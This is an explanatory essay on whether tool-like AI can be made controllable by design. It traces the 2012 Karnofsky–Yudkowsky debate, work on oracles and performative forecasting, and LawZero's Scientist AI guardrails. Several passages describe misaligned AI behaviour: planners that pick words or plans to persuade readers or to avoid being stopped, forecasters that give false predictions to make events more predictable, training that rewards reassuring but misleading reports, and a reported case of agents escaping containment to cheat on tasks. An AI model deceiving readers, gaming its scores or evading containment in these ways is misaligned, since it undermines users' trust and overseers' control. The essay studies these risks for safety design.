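# Can a tool-like AI be controlled by design, and would that make it safe?

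## What is a tool-like AI, and what does it mean to control one by design?

A tool AI gives people information or does a bounded task for them, and leaves them to choose and carry out actions. The standard example is the route planner on a phone, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and shows the best one on a map. The driver can follow that route, change the settings to see another, or close the app. For more than a decade, researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI have argued over whether far more capable systems could work this way, and whether that would make them safe.

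LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His 2012 critique of an AI safety charity, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, uses Google Maps to explain how tools differ from agents, which are AIs that choose and carry out actions to bring about a goal. In his account, both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. A tool then shows the user A, its likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent executes A. If the route planner were connected to a car's steering and pedals, the whole system would be an agent, even if the route-finding code were unchanged.

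Definitions of an agent differ in how much independence they require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. A self-driving car with a safety driver would not meet this definition, but it is also hard to call it a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the car steers while the person only watches.

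An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. In the older literature, this meant something different from a tool. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles described either an AI with hostile goals, locked in a box and made to answer, or an AI with a goal so carefully designed that answering helpfully would satisfy it. A tool like Google Maps has no motive of either kind. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, makes a related distinction with Richardson and other colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They describe the earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence, and propose to train a system so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all. The distinction matters because a system with a goal could pick its answers for their effect on the reader,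 and so influence what the reader does even though the reader takes every action.

### Narrow is not the same as tool-like

Narrow AI is competent in one or a few domains, such as chess or protein structures, while general AI is competent in many. Both kinds include systems that act on their own and systems that leave the action to people.

| | People take the actions | The AI takes the actions |
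|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A route planner | A self-driving car; a bot that bids in auctions |
| **General** | A language model that only answers questions | The same model, able to send email, query databases and run code |

People often conflate the two properties, partly because some definitions combine them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI at least as good as people at almost any cognitive task. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that such a system would, by implication, be highly autonomous. Under that definition, a general AI that leaves action to people would not count as AGI, however capable it became. Without the autonomy requirement, a tool-like AGI is at least conceivable, and Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI that way by default.

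The bottom row of the table also shows how easily a tool can become an agent. Developers usually do this by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and acts on its outputs. A scaffold can turn a model that answers questions into a system that takes actions, without changing the model itself.

### Two accounts of what makes an AI dangerous

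An AI can be narrow or general, and a tool or an agent. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep The Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI with high levels of three properties at once: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, this combination makes humans so effective and would also allow machines to replace them wholesale.

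For the rest of the diagram, Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* in *Keep The Future Human* treats systems with only one of the properties to a high degree as the least troubling. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable; a small language model is general but weak and passive; AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is extremely capable at one game. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre expects them to need major efforts to manage. Systems outside the middle of the diagram can still be dangerous. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to show the difference, since a chainsaw can take your leg off but isn't dangerous in the way that an animal with its own inclinations is.

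Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for systems outside the middle that people can reliably control. This definition is wider than Karnofsky's because it includes the bidding bot, which places its own bids. It also includes composite systems, in which several limited components, some AI and some conventional software, work together in ways that people can monitor. An argument for Tool AI in Aguirre's sense is therefore not necessarily an argument for systems that never act.

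The diagram is out of date in one respect. In 2025 Aguirre could describe existing AI as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous within a limited scope. General systems have since moved towards the middle of the diagram. The Singapore document reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that the agents also became more autonomous. Both trends continued into 2026.

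*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), by a group at LawZero, starts from agency instead. It bases agency on three pillars, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

*Affordances* are the actions a system can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight. A chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code.

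*Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred outcome. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) is not goal-directed if its training rewards it only for assigning accurate probabilities. But if its designers count errors on one category double, it acquires a slight preference.

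*Intelligence*, the remaining pillar, covers learning, memory and reasoning, and the efficient use of all three.

An entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars: intelligence, goals and affordances. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. Without affordances, even a brilliant system with firm goals cannot affect the world. If it has affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them in one direction rather than another. LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence and reduces the other two.

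The two schemes share only one property, intelligence. LawZero's pillars don't include generality, and Aguirre's circles don't include goals. So they can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Suppose a system answers questions on any subject better than the best human experts but has no goals. For LawZero, that is roughly the system to aim for. On Aguirre's diagram, it already combines two of the three properties and would need to be managed with great care.

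Fornasiere and colleagues also disagree with Karnofsky about chess engines. They use a chess engine as their example of goal-directedness, while Karnofsky listed the engine Rybka among programs that work as tools and have no overarching want. Both descriptions are defensible. An engine used for analysis ranks moves by how well they serve the aim of winning, which is a preference of a sort, but it can only display those moves. Calling a system a tool specifies who carries out the action but leaves open what, if anything, the system's calculations favour.

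### Building control in

An AI is controllable when it does what its operator directs, stays within the limits people set for it, and stops when told. Control by design means that this behavior comes from how people build and train the system, rather than from watching what it does as it runs and correcting it afterwards.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a similar distinction between control and oversight in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define control as something applied before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight mostly comes afterwards, or through policy and governance, and aims to detect and correct failures. Their clearest example of built-in control is an engine's fuel injection pump, which works too quickly for a person to supervise, so engineers define its limits in advance and enforce them in code. That is enough only because the engineers can specify every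 relevant part of the system and every situation in which the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood think such controls become impossible to design if the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained, at least until research on mathematically provable models of the world succeeds. This is a large part of why narrow systems appeal to people who want control by design.

The Singapore document uses "control" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean monitoring a system after its developers have created it and intervening where necessary. It places what Manheim and Homewood would call control before deployment under development, the stage at which engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it does so.

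The boundary is also not perfectly sharp. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe it as two systems, a line and an overseer, or as one system that includes its own inspection. The same choice arises with a guardrail, a check that blocks an output or an action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. If the builders make every output and action pass through the guardrail, it seems fair to count it as part of the design. By contrast, a company that searches last week's logs for bad answers is overseeing the system after the fact.

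Aguirre wants a design to provide a high level of assurance. People should be closely involved in what the system does and should not delegate the key decisions to it. To the extent that the system does act alone, it should have guarantees that limit its scope. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number, much as engineers in other safety-critical industries calculate and publish the mean time between failures. The ideal reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already produce such proofs for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI systems that write proofs will extend them to much more complicated software, but concedes that this is very ambitious.

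Advocates of control by design can also support monitoring. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a wider arrangement that includes independent verification and operational controls. The disagreement is over how much of the safety the design can provide.

### The argument to be tested

The hope behind tool-like AI comes down to two premises.

1. People can build a capable, tool-like AI so that it stays controllable.
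2. A controllable AI is safe.

If both are true, people can build a capable AI that is safe. The reasoning is valid, so everything depends on the premises.

In the first premise, "capable" means good enough to compete with the agents that companies already sell, which excludes simple systems such as pocket calculators that are clearly controllable. "Stays" means that the system must remain controllable outside the laboratory, including in situations its builders did not foresee and in the hands of people who may want to alter it. Manheim and Homewood point out that a user can retrain a model to reverse its safety mechanisms. They class this as a circumvention of control rather than an absence of control from the start.

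The second premise looks almost like a truism because the definition of "controllable" doesn't say who the operator is, only that somebody directs the system, sets its limits and tells it to stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) puts the question of who is in control near the centre of its account. It proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is therefore always relative to a particular person or group, and to a particular level of goal, so one party may be firmly in control of a situation in which another has lost control.

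The operator of a language model could be the developer that trains it, the business that builds a product on it, or the customer who types in requests. Anyone who steals the model's parameters also becomes an operator. So does anyone who downloads a model with open weights, meaning one whose parameters the developer has released for all to run and modify. The system can be fully controllable for each of these operators while everyone else has no say in what it does.

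We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of harm. Suppose a route planner sends an ambulance down a road that closed last week. The planner has failed the people who rely on it, and a better design might have prevented the delay. Now suppose a burglar asks the same planner for the fastest way out of a neighbourhood and gets an excellent answer. This is misuse, which is harm that a person does through an AI that works as that person intends. Making the planner more accurate and obedient would help the ambulance but would not prevent misuse.

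Some harms don't fit neatly into either description. A route planner that serves a whole city may send thousands of drivers through one quiet street, even though each driver got the route they asked for and none meant to harm the residents. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the drivers control their journeys, while the residents have lost some control over their street.

Formal work on control has the same limit. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study corrigibility, the property of following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. They define a variant called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, the retention of human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user. These guarantees are valuable to the user, but they don't cover other people, such as the residents of a house the user is burgling.

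Bengio and colleagues at LawZero limit their safety argument to harm that arises from the system's own hidden goals, and exclude harm caused by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues, also at LawZero, accept that a system without agency could still be misused, and conclude that someone will have to restrict and regulate access to it.

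## Can an AI plan without acting?

Karnofsky's case for tool AI depends on how planning programs are structured. If the code that finds the best action is separate from the code that uses it, programmers can make the program show the answer to a person instead of acting on it. He thought nearly all existing software has this structure, so he expected AGI to have it too. Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "show the answer to a person" is much harder to specify than it sounds.

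### Replacing "execute" with "report"

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong user's repost of part of Karnofsky's critique, starts from ordinary software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well display its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky generalised from such cases, without much confidence, to intelligence itself, which seemed to him to involve considering and scoring possible actions before performing any. If a program works this way, its programmers can leave out the instructions for carrying out the actions.

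He had sketched such a program a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, which Karnofsky and Tallinn published with *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). In outline:

```
goal = interpret(user's request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, goal)
    remember the action if its score is the highest yet
report(best action)
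```

Karnofsky took the data and the list of actions as fixed. Interpreting the request needed only human-level skill. The program's last line would open something like the Google Maps display, which would break the chosen action into parts and show predictions for different times and conditions. Only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He pictured it predicting the way humans do, but with better hardware and more data.

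The sketch also shows why he expected no deception. The program picks the action with the highest score, but it doesn't use scores to choose the wording of its report. Scoring ends before the last line runs, and nothing in the code raises a score when the user accepts the advice. Such a program could misread a question and rank a terrible option at the top, but nothing in its code would lead it to disguise that option.

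Many people expected AGI to emerge from a program that rewrites its own code, and expected the result to be an agent. Karnofsky doubted both. He thought developers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of ability, and end up with another tool. He also thought that any program able to improve its own general intelligence would already be extremely useful as a tool. In the emails to Tallinn, he added that such improvement might be slow, because the human ability to predict came from millions of years of trial and error that a program could not repeat. Tallinn was unconvinced. He thought a nonhuman mind would probably find easy gains, because evolution had selected for the survival of genes and worked under severe constraints.

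Critics also pointed out that a good planner needs data, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would take its existing data as given. It might have a short list of safe ways to fetch more, such as querying Google. For anything else, it would display what data it needed and why, and people would decide whether to collect it. They could later drop particular human review steps once experience had shown that the tool's proposals worked as intended.

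Tallinn worried most about the prediction function, which he thought hid all the potential problems. He argued that a program given a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, would contain powerful subsystems working towards an answer, and that something would have to stop them from taking over computing resources to find it. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that he saw no way for a formula that turns data into predictions to interfere with the world. His reply seems right for a program with a fixed allowance of time and memory, but it is less reassuring for one that can obtain more of either.

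Tallinn also described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends it. Karnofsky conceded that such a loop would probably turn the tool into an agent, but he doubted that sensible people would build one. His doubt was more about people's behaviour than about code. Tallinn gave a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said that this was close to his position, but not exactly it.

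### Four unspecified parts

Yudkowsky called four components of the same pseudocode magical, meaning that nobody had said how they would work. They were the understanding of the user's wishes, the model of the world, the search for a plan, and the explanation.

Yudkowsky began with the search, because no planner can check every possible action. Even a route planner uses shortcuts that skip most routes, and some of these shortcuts can miss the best one. For open-ended problems, the plan it chooses depends partly on the goal and partly on which plans the search can easily generate. Yudkowsky also thought that a faster copy of human intuition would not be enough. Computer scientists needed decades of mathematics and a lot of new code to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that improves on human solutions would also have to do original research and write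 programs, so it would have to be much more capable than Karnofsky's sketch suggests.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about the world model in the comments under Yudkowsky's article. Karnofsky's test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. He imagined a program that could compute a good approximation of AIXI's plan, print the plan with one fixed routine, and answer questions about the plan's effects with another, but had no code for carrying it out. People would inspect the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then implement it by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI would have nothing intelligible to print. It predicts its next sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what any of them represents. Its goals concern only its own inputs, and its plans are just sequences of output signals.

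Karnofsky hadn't meant to recommend AIXI. On the wider point, he reasonably answered that a printout of Google Maps' calculations would mean nothing to a driver either, yet its developers built a display that explains the result well enough to use. Yudkowsky countered with the example of Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, where the winning entry blended 107 algorithms. In his view, developers have to work to get readable reasons from a system, and they usually don't get them.

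Even if the search and the world model work, the program still needs to know what the user cares about. Any action has far too many consequences to list, so a user who asks what effect a plan will have is asking only about the effects that matter to them. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the program doesn't know that people value their music, it may not list the loss as an effect. The user would then approve the plan after reading a summary that was true but incomplete.

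Most of the later debate focused on the explanation. Yudkowsky's example was a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People cannot confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. They can make the protein and test it, so this case is less hopeless than he implied, and a computer can likewise check a mathematical proof that no person understands. But nobody can test a twenty-year economic plan before deciding whether to adopt it. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) makes the same point about any plan with large effects. The top-ranked plan would be a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, rather than an option with an obvious label such as "kill all humans". The reader would depend on the program's summary to know where the steps led. Armstrong thought that writing good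 summaries was nearly the whole problem. Developers could train the program on toy problems, but they couldn't tell good summaries from bad ones for the plans that matter most, because they wouldn't understand the plans themselves.

A natural remedy is to require reports that people understand and find helpful. Yudkowsky warned that the program would then have to model the reader and choose among possible explanations by their predicted effect, so the reader would become one of the things it optimises.

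### When the misleading report wins

Suppose a homeowner asks a planner to cut the heating bill. The planner finds that sealing the air vents would save £600 a year. Records of similar houses show that 40% developed mould after their owners sealed the vents, and the planner's model uses the correct figure. Its three candidate reports recommend the same plan but give different chances of mould. The planner also predicts how likely the homeowner is to go ahead after reading each report.

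| Report | Stated chance of mould | Inaccuracy penalty | Chance that the homeowner seals the vents | Expected saving | Expected gain if mould costs £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0.24 | 10% | £60 | −£20 |
| Soft | 20% | 0.28 | 50% | £300 | −£100 |
| Reassuring | 0% | 0.40 | 90% | £540 | −£180 |

The penalty is the average squared difference between the stated chance of mould and the outcome in each recorded house, counting mould as 1 and no mould as 0. The plain report has the lowest penalty, so the planner chooses it when scoring reports by accuracy. If the planner instead scores reports by the saving they bring about, the reassuring report has by far the highest score.

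The last column shows that scoring by outcome doesn't always favour the misleading report. Once the score includes a £2,000 repair bill for mould, sealing the vents loses £200 on average, and the plain report scores higher because it puts most readers off sealing them. If only 5% of houses developed mould, sealing the vents would gain £500 on average, but a homeowner who dreads mould might still refuse after reading the true figure, in which case the reassuring report would score higher. In general, a misleading report scores higher whenever it leads the reader to a higher-scoring choice than the truth would. This can happen because the score omits something the reader cares about, or because the reader would choose badly if told the truth.

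A designer might try to combine the two scores by deducting a fixed amount for each point of inaccuracy penalty. In the original example, where the score counts only the saving, the reassuring report still scores highest if the deduction is below £2,000 per point. The soft report scores highest between £2,000 and £6,000, and the plain report above £6,000. The designer has no obvious way to know in advance that the deduction must exceed £6,000.

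Karnofsky's program avoids this problem because a fixed routine writes its report. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of search in *Superintelligence 16* (2014). A tool can search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if someone followed it, or for a string of words that would produce many paperclips if someone read it. Only the search for words rewards persuasion. In the search for plans, an effective plan that sounds appalling still ranks above a weaker one that sounds attractive. The reader may still fail to notice that a plan would have a perverse result, but the search does not select for plans that hide such results.

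The distinction depends on what the prediction function predicts, which the pseudocode leaves open. A commenter on Karnofsky's reposted objection asked whether it predicts what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program outputs it. If it predicts the effects of the output, the program is scoring its own words, even though its last line of code only displays them. Predicting what would happen if people carried out the action is safer, but the resulting advice may be impractical because real people abandon plans halfway.

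Armstrong showed how persuasion can return if the planner takes human behaviour into account. A plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would achieve little and score badly, because people would stop it after a death or two. The plans that score well are the ones people never stop, either because they are happy with the results or because they notice the harm too late. A planner that predicts human behaviour will therefore tend to select such plans, even if the routine that prints them reports them accurately. Armstrong added that a superintelligent planner is itself a valuable resource, so many high-scoring plans would involve giving it more to do.

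A fixed report therefore eliminates the danger that the AI will choose words for their effect on the reader. It doesn't help if the AI misunderstands the request, omits a side effect or produces a plan too complicated to check. Any planner can have these problems, including a human consultant, though a consultant's plans are usually simple enough for a client to question.

### Oracles and forecasts that make themselves true

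Researchers working on oracles had already met several of these difficulties. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a powerful optimiser with different values from ours is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". He thought that a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, for instance which information to acquire. Karnofsky found this vague, since existing software decides what to compute without any wider aim. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky had their paper in mind, among others, when he complained about boxed agents.

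Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers oracles with and without goals, according to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 15*. Bostrom compares oracles with genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. Each could more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them makes little difference to what they can ultimately do. He also thinks it is less obvious than it seems which kind is safest, partly because an oracle or a genie gives so much power to whoever instructs it.

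Grace understood Bostrom to argue that a strong enough search process in a tool amounts to a goal. She wasn't persuaded that this applies to every useful machine. For example, a program could be given someone's plans and describe the main consequences. It would select an unusually apt description from a vast number of possible sentences, but it would select for accuracy and not for effect on the world.

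A forecast can change what it describes, so its accuracy can be hard to separate from its effect. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, the patient despairs and dies, and the answer turns out to be accurate and to involve no medical costs. The mould figures didn't have this problem because they came from past houses, which no report could influence.

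*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies such forecasts mathematically. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. The squared penalty in the mould example is one such rule, but this guarantee assumes that the forecast does not influence the event. The paper drops that assumption by introducing a function *f*, such that if the forecaster announces probability *p*, the event then has probability *f*(*p*). An honest forecast is a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*.

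In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The chance of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

This gives three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, each of which comes true if the newspaper prints it. Applying the squared penalty to their formula gives these results:

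| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same penalty, so the score gives no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive over one that probably won't. Announcing that a run is certain gets the lowest penalty. The announcement is false, since the chance of a run would then be only 95%, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the small error adds little to the penalty. An AI that took its own influence into account and cared only about its accuracy score would make that announcement. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same incentive for oracles in general, since those judged on accuracy do better by making events more predictable.

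Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the bank example is not unusual. For every strictly proper rule, they can construct a situation with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about *f*, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is a forecast of complete certainty. This is because a very small misstatement barely lowers the score under a proper rule. If the misstatement also pushes events towards certainty, the gain in score is larger than the loss. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

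Better scoring rules can help in some cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that scoring rules for such events can also bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, provided the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome. They prove that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters, in which a forecaster gains nothing by making the world more predictable if its rivals' scores rise as much as its own.

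All of this applies to a forecaster that chooses its answer for its consequences. Karnofsky's tool doesn't do this, and developers may be able to train a system without ever rewarding it for doing so. But there are still three honest forecasts about the bank. If the newspaper asks what will happen once readers have seen the forecast, even a forecaster that ignores the consequences must give one of the three, and the bank's survival may depend on which. The newspaper could instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question can have a single answer, though the prediction may no longer hold once it is published.

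### Do the steps separate in language models?

Researchers can now check part of this debate against today's language models. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They then train it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For conversation, the score often comes from people's ratings of the replies or from another model that imitates those ratings. For programming and similar work, it can depend on whether the task succeeded.

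Execution has stayed separate from planning, much as Karnofsky expected. A language model produces text, and a command to delete a file does nothing until some other program runs it. That program, called the scaffold, is today's version of Tallinn's "master" loop. Its developers can make it show each command to a person and wait for approval. This works for models far more capable than any Karnofsky could cite in 2012.

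Reporting has not stayed separate from planning. One network produces both the plan and its description, instead of one function predicting outcomes, another rating them and a fixed routine printing the result. Reinforcement can shape both the plan and the description at once. Training on people's ratings scores a report by its effect on a reader, which is what Yudkowsky and Armstrong warned about. If the raters in the heating example like good news and can't check the mould figure, the reassuring report gets the highest ratings, and training makes similar reports more common. This can happen even if no one intends it and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. How often it happens depends on what the raters can verify, and developers can reward accuracy directly when a question has a checkable answer.

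Karnofsky also expected people to understand prediction well enough to write the algorithm themselves. In his emails to Tallinn, he found it hard to imagine a program learning general intelligence by trial and error, because it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. Training on a vast supply of human writing turned out to be a good enough substitute, but the resulting networks are about as hard to interpret as Yudkowsky feared.

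Yudkowsky's worry about the user's wishes has held up less well. In 2012 he listed understanding human language among the very hard problems a tool's designers would have to solve. Models trained on human writing can now usually infer much of what a request leaves unsaid, and most would infer that people want to keep their music. But whether a model's answer mentions the music depends on what its training rewarded.

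He also suspected that people reason about consequences whenever they speak, even when it doesn't feel that way. If so, some of that reasoning is in the text that models learn from. A model trained only to predict human writing can produce a sales pitch or a fraudster's letter, because people have written such things to influence readers.

At the approval step in a scaffold, a person can read a one-line command, but most people will approve a program of several thousand lines based only on the model's summary.

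## Can an AI be trained to predict without goals of its own?

A language model may mention or omit the drawbacks of a plan, depending on what its training rewarded. LawZero's Scientist AI is an attempt to train a system to give its best estimate of the truth, regardless of what people will do with the answer.

Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that both stages of current training, imitating human writing and reinforcement learning, give models goals that nobody chose. He thinks this may explain recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks.

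The proposed alternative has changed over time. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described a system with a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They expected people to use it for scientific research, checking the actions of less trustworthy agents, and building more capable AI safely. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the parts as a generator of ideas and an estimator of probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator judges them before they have any effect.

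Bengio and colleagues published the formal version in July 2026. Its estimator is the Predictor, and an Explainer does much of the generator's work.

### Recording who said what

The pipeline starts by rewriting the training data. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that this website made the claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. LawZero calls this rewriting contextualization. Only measurements, program outputs, and proven theorems appear as direct statements. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, becomes a record of what somebody said.

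Users can then ask what a certain kind of person would say about a subject, or use the factual wording to ask whether something is true. An ordinary language model doesn't offer this choice, because its training text presents facts and claims in the same form.

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. This is the probability of a statement after updating an initial estimate, called the prior, on all the evidence according to the rules of probability. Suppose that a bridge is closed on 10% of days. A local news site reports a closure on 80% of the days when the bridge is closed and, by mistake, on 5% of the days when it is open. If the site reports a closure today, the posterior probability that the bridge is closed is

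(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

If a hundred other sites copy the report without checking it, the figure is still 64%, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claim. A Predictor trained on contextualized data would mainly learn about the people who make the claim.

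In the formal paper, the prior covers causal models, which are sets of equations for how each fact about the world depends on others. Models with shorter descriptions start with higher probability. The posterior, given the whole dataset, assigns a probability to every statement people could express in words, mathematics or code. Nobody can compute this exactly, so LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate it. The training loss, which measures the network's error, reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. The network starts from random settings rather than an existing language model because a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals.

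Nearly all the data will be records of claims, which would give the Predictor little practice in judging facts. The Explainer, a trained component that proposes hidden causes for each record, is meant to supply that practice. When the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and it can add others, such as that the author was joking. The Predictor gives each cause a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that the causes together explain the records better.

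Bengio and colleagues expect factual causes to dominate because a single fact can explain many texts. If a compound really is poisonous, that fact accounts for a warning label, a coroner's report and a chemistry textbook in another language, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. This seems plausible for chemistry but less obvious for subjects in which most writers copy one another or share the same bias. The formal paper treats the expectation as an assumption to test.

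The Explainer also helps with hard questions after training. The Predictor can answer directly, or the Explainer can suggest several sets of intermediate statements for it to assess. In the second case, the system averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the intermediate statements might form a sketch of a proof. A user can read them along with the answer, which gives them more to check than a probability alone.

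### Blocking risky answers

A scaffold stands between the Predictor and the user. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out, and again if it doesn't. It then compares the log-odds of the two. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

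excess log-odds = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

If the excess reaches a threshold, written α, the system gives no prediction. With an illustrative threshold of 1, the rule works as follows.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 40% | 50% | 0.41 | Release |

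For rare harms, the rule is sensitive to how many times more likely the harm becomes, but it is more lenient about harms that are already likely. An answer that raises the risk from 40% to 50% passes, although it adds far more risk in absolute terms than one that raises it from 0.1% to 1%. A designer could block all three answers by lowering the threshold to 0.4, but this would also withhold many harmless answers.

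The rule also assumes that giving no answer is safe. That is reasonable for a question about chemistry, but not when a doctor needs to know a dose in an emergency. The formal paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose twenty answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of the same harm. Each answer passes easily on its own, but together they add 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, on the excess risk from the whole series of answers. They note that checking answers one at a time does not guarantee that the total stays under this limit, so the developers of a real system would have to show separately that it does.

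The same check can apply to another AI's actions. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch causes harm, and the scaffold would block the installation if that chance was too high.

### Ignoring consequences in training

Consequence-invariance is the rule that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Nothing in the loss, the network updates or the choice between saved versions may favour a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The rule covers actual, predicted and desired effects.

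In the example of the homeowner's air vents, developers could score the mould figure against records of past houses, but asking homeowners to rate the reports would break the rule, because a rating is an effect of the report. The rule also forbids releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true more often. That would favour a forecaster that makes events easier to predict, although it would be normal quality control for most products. Developers may add what happened after release to the dataset for a later training run, where it is treated like any other evidence.

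The Predictor must still be able to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, for the guardrail to work. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking it about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. In the formal paper, the Predictor instead learns to answer questions of the form "if the system published the figure *q*, how likely would this event be?" Training treats *q* as given, so it does not reward the Predictor for choosing one figure over another. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that ensuring accurate answers to such questions was still an open problem.

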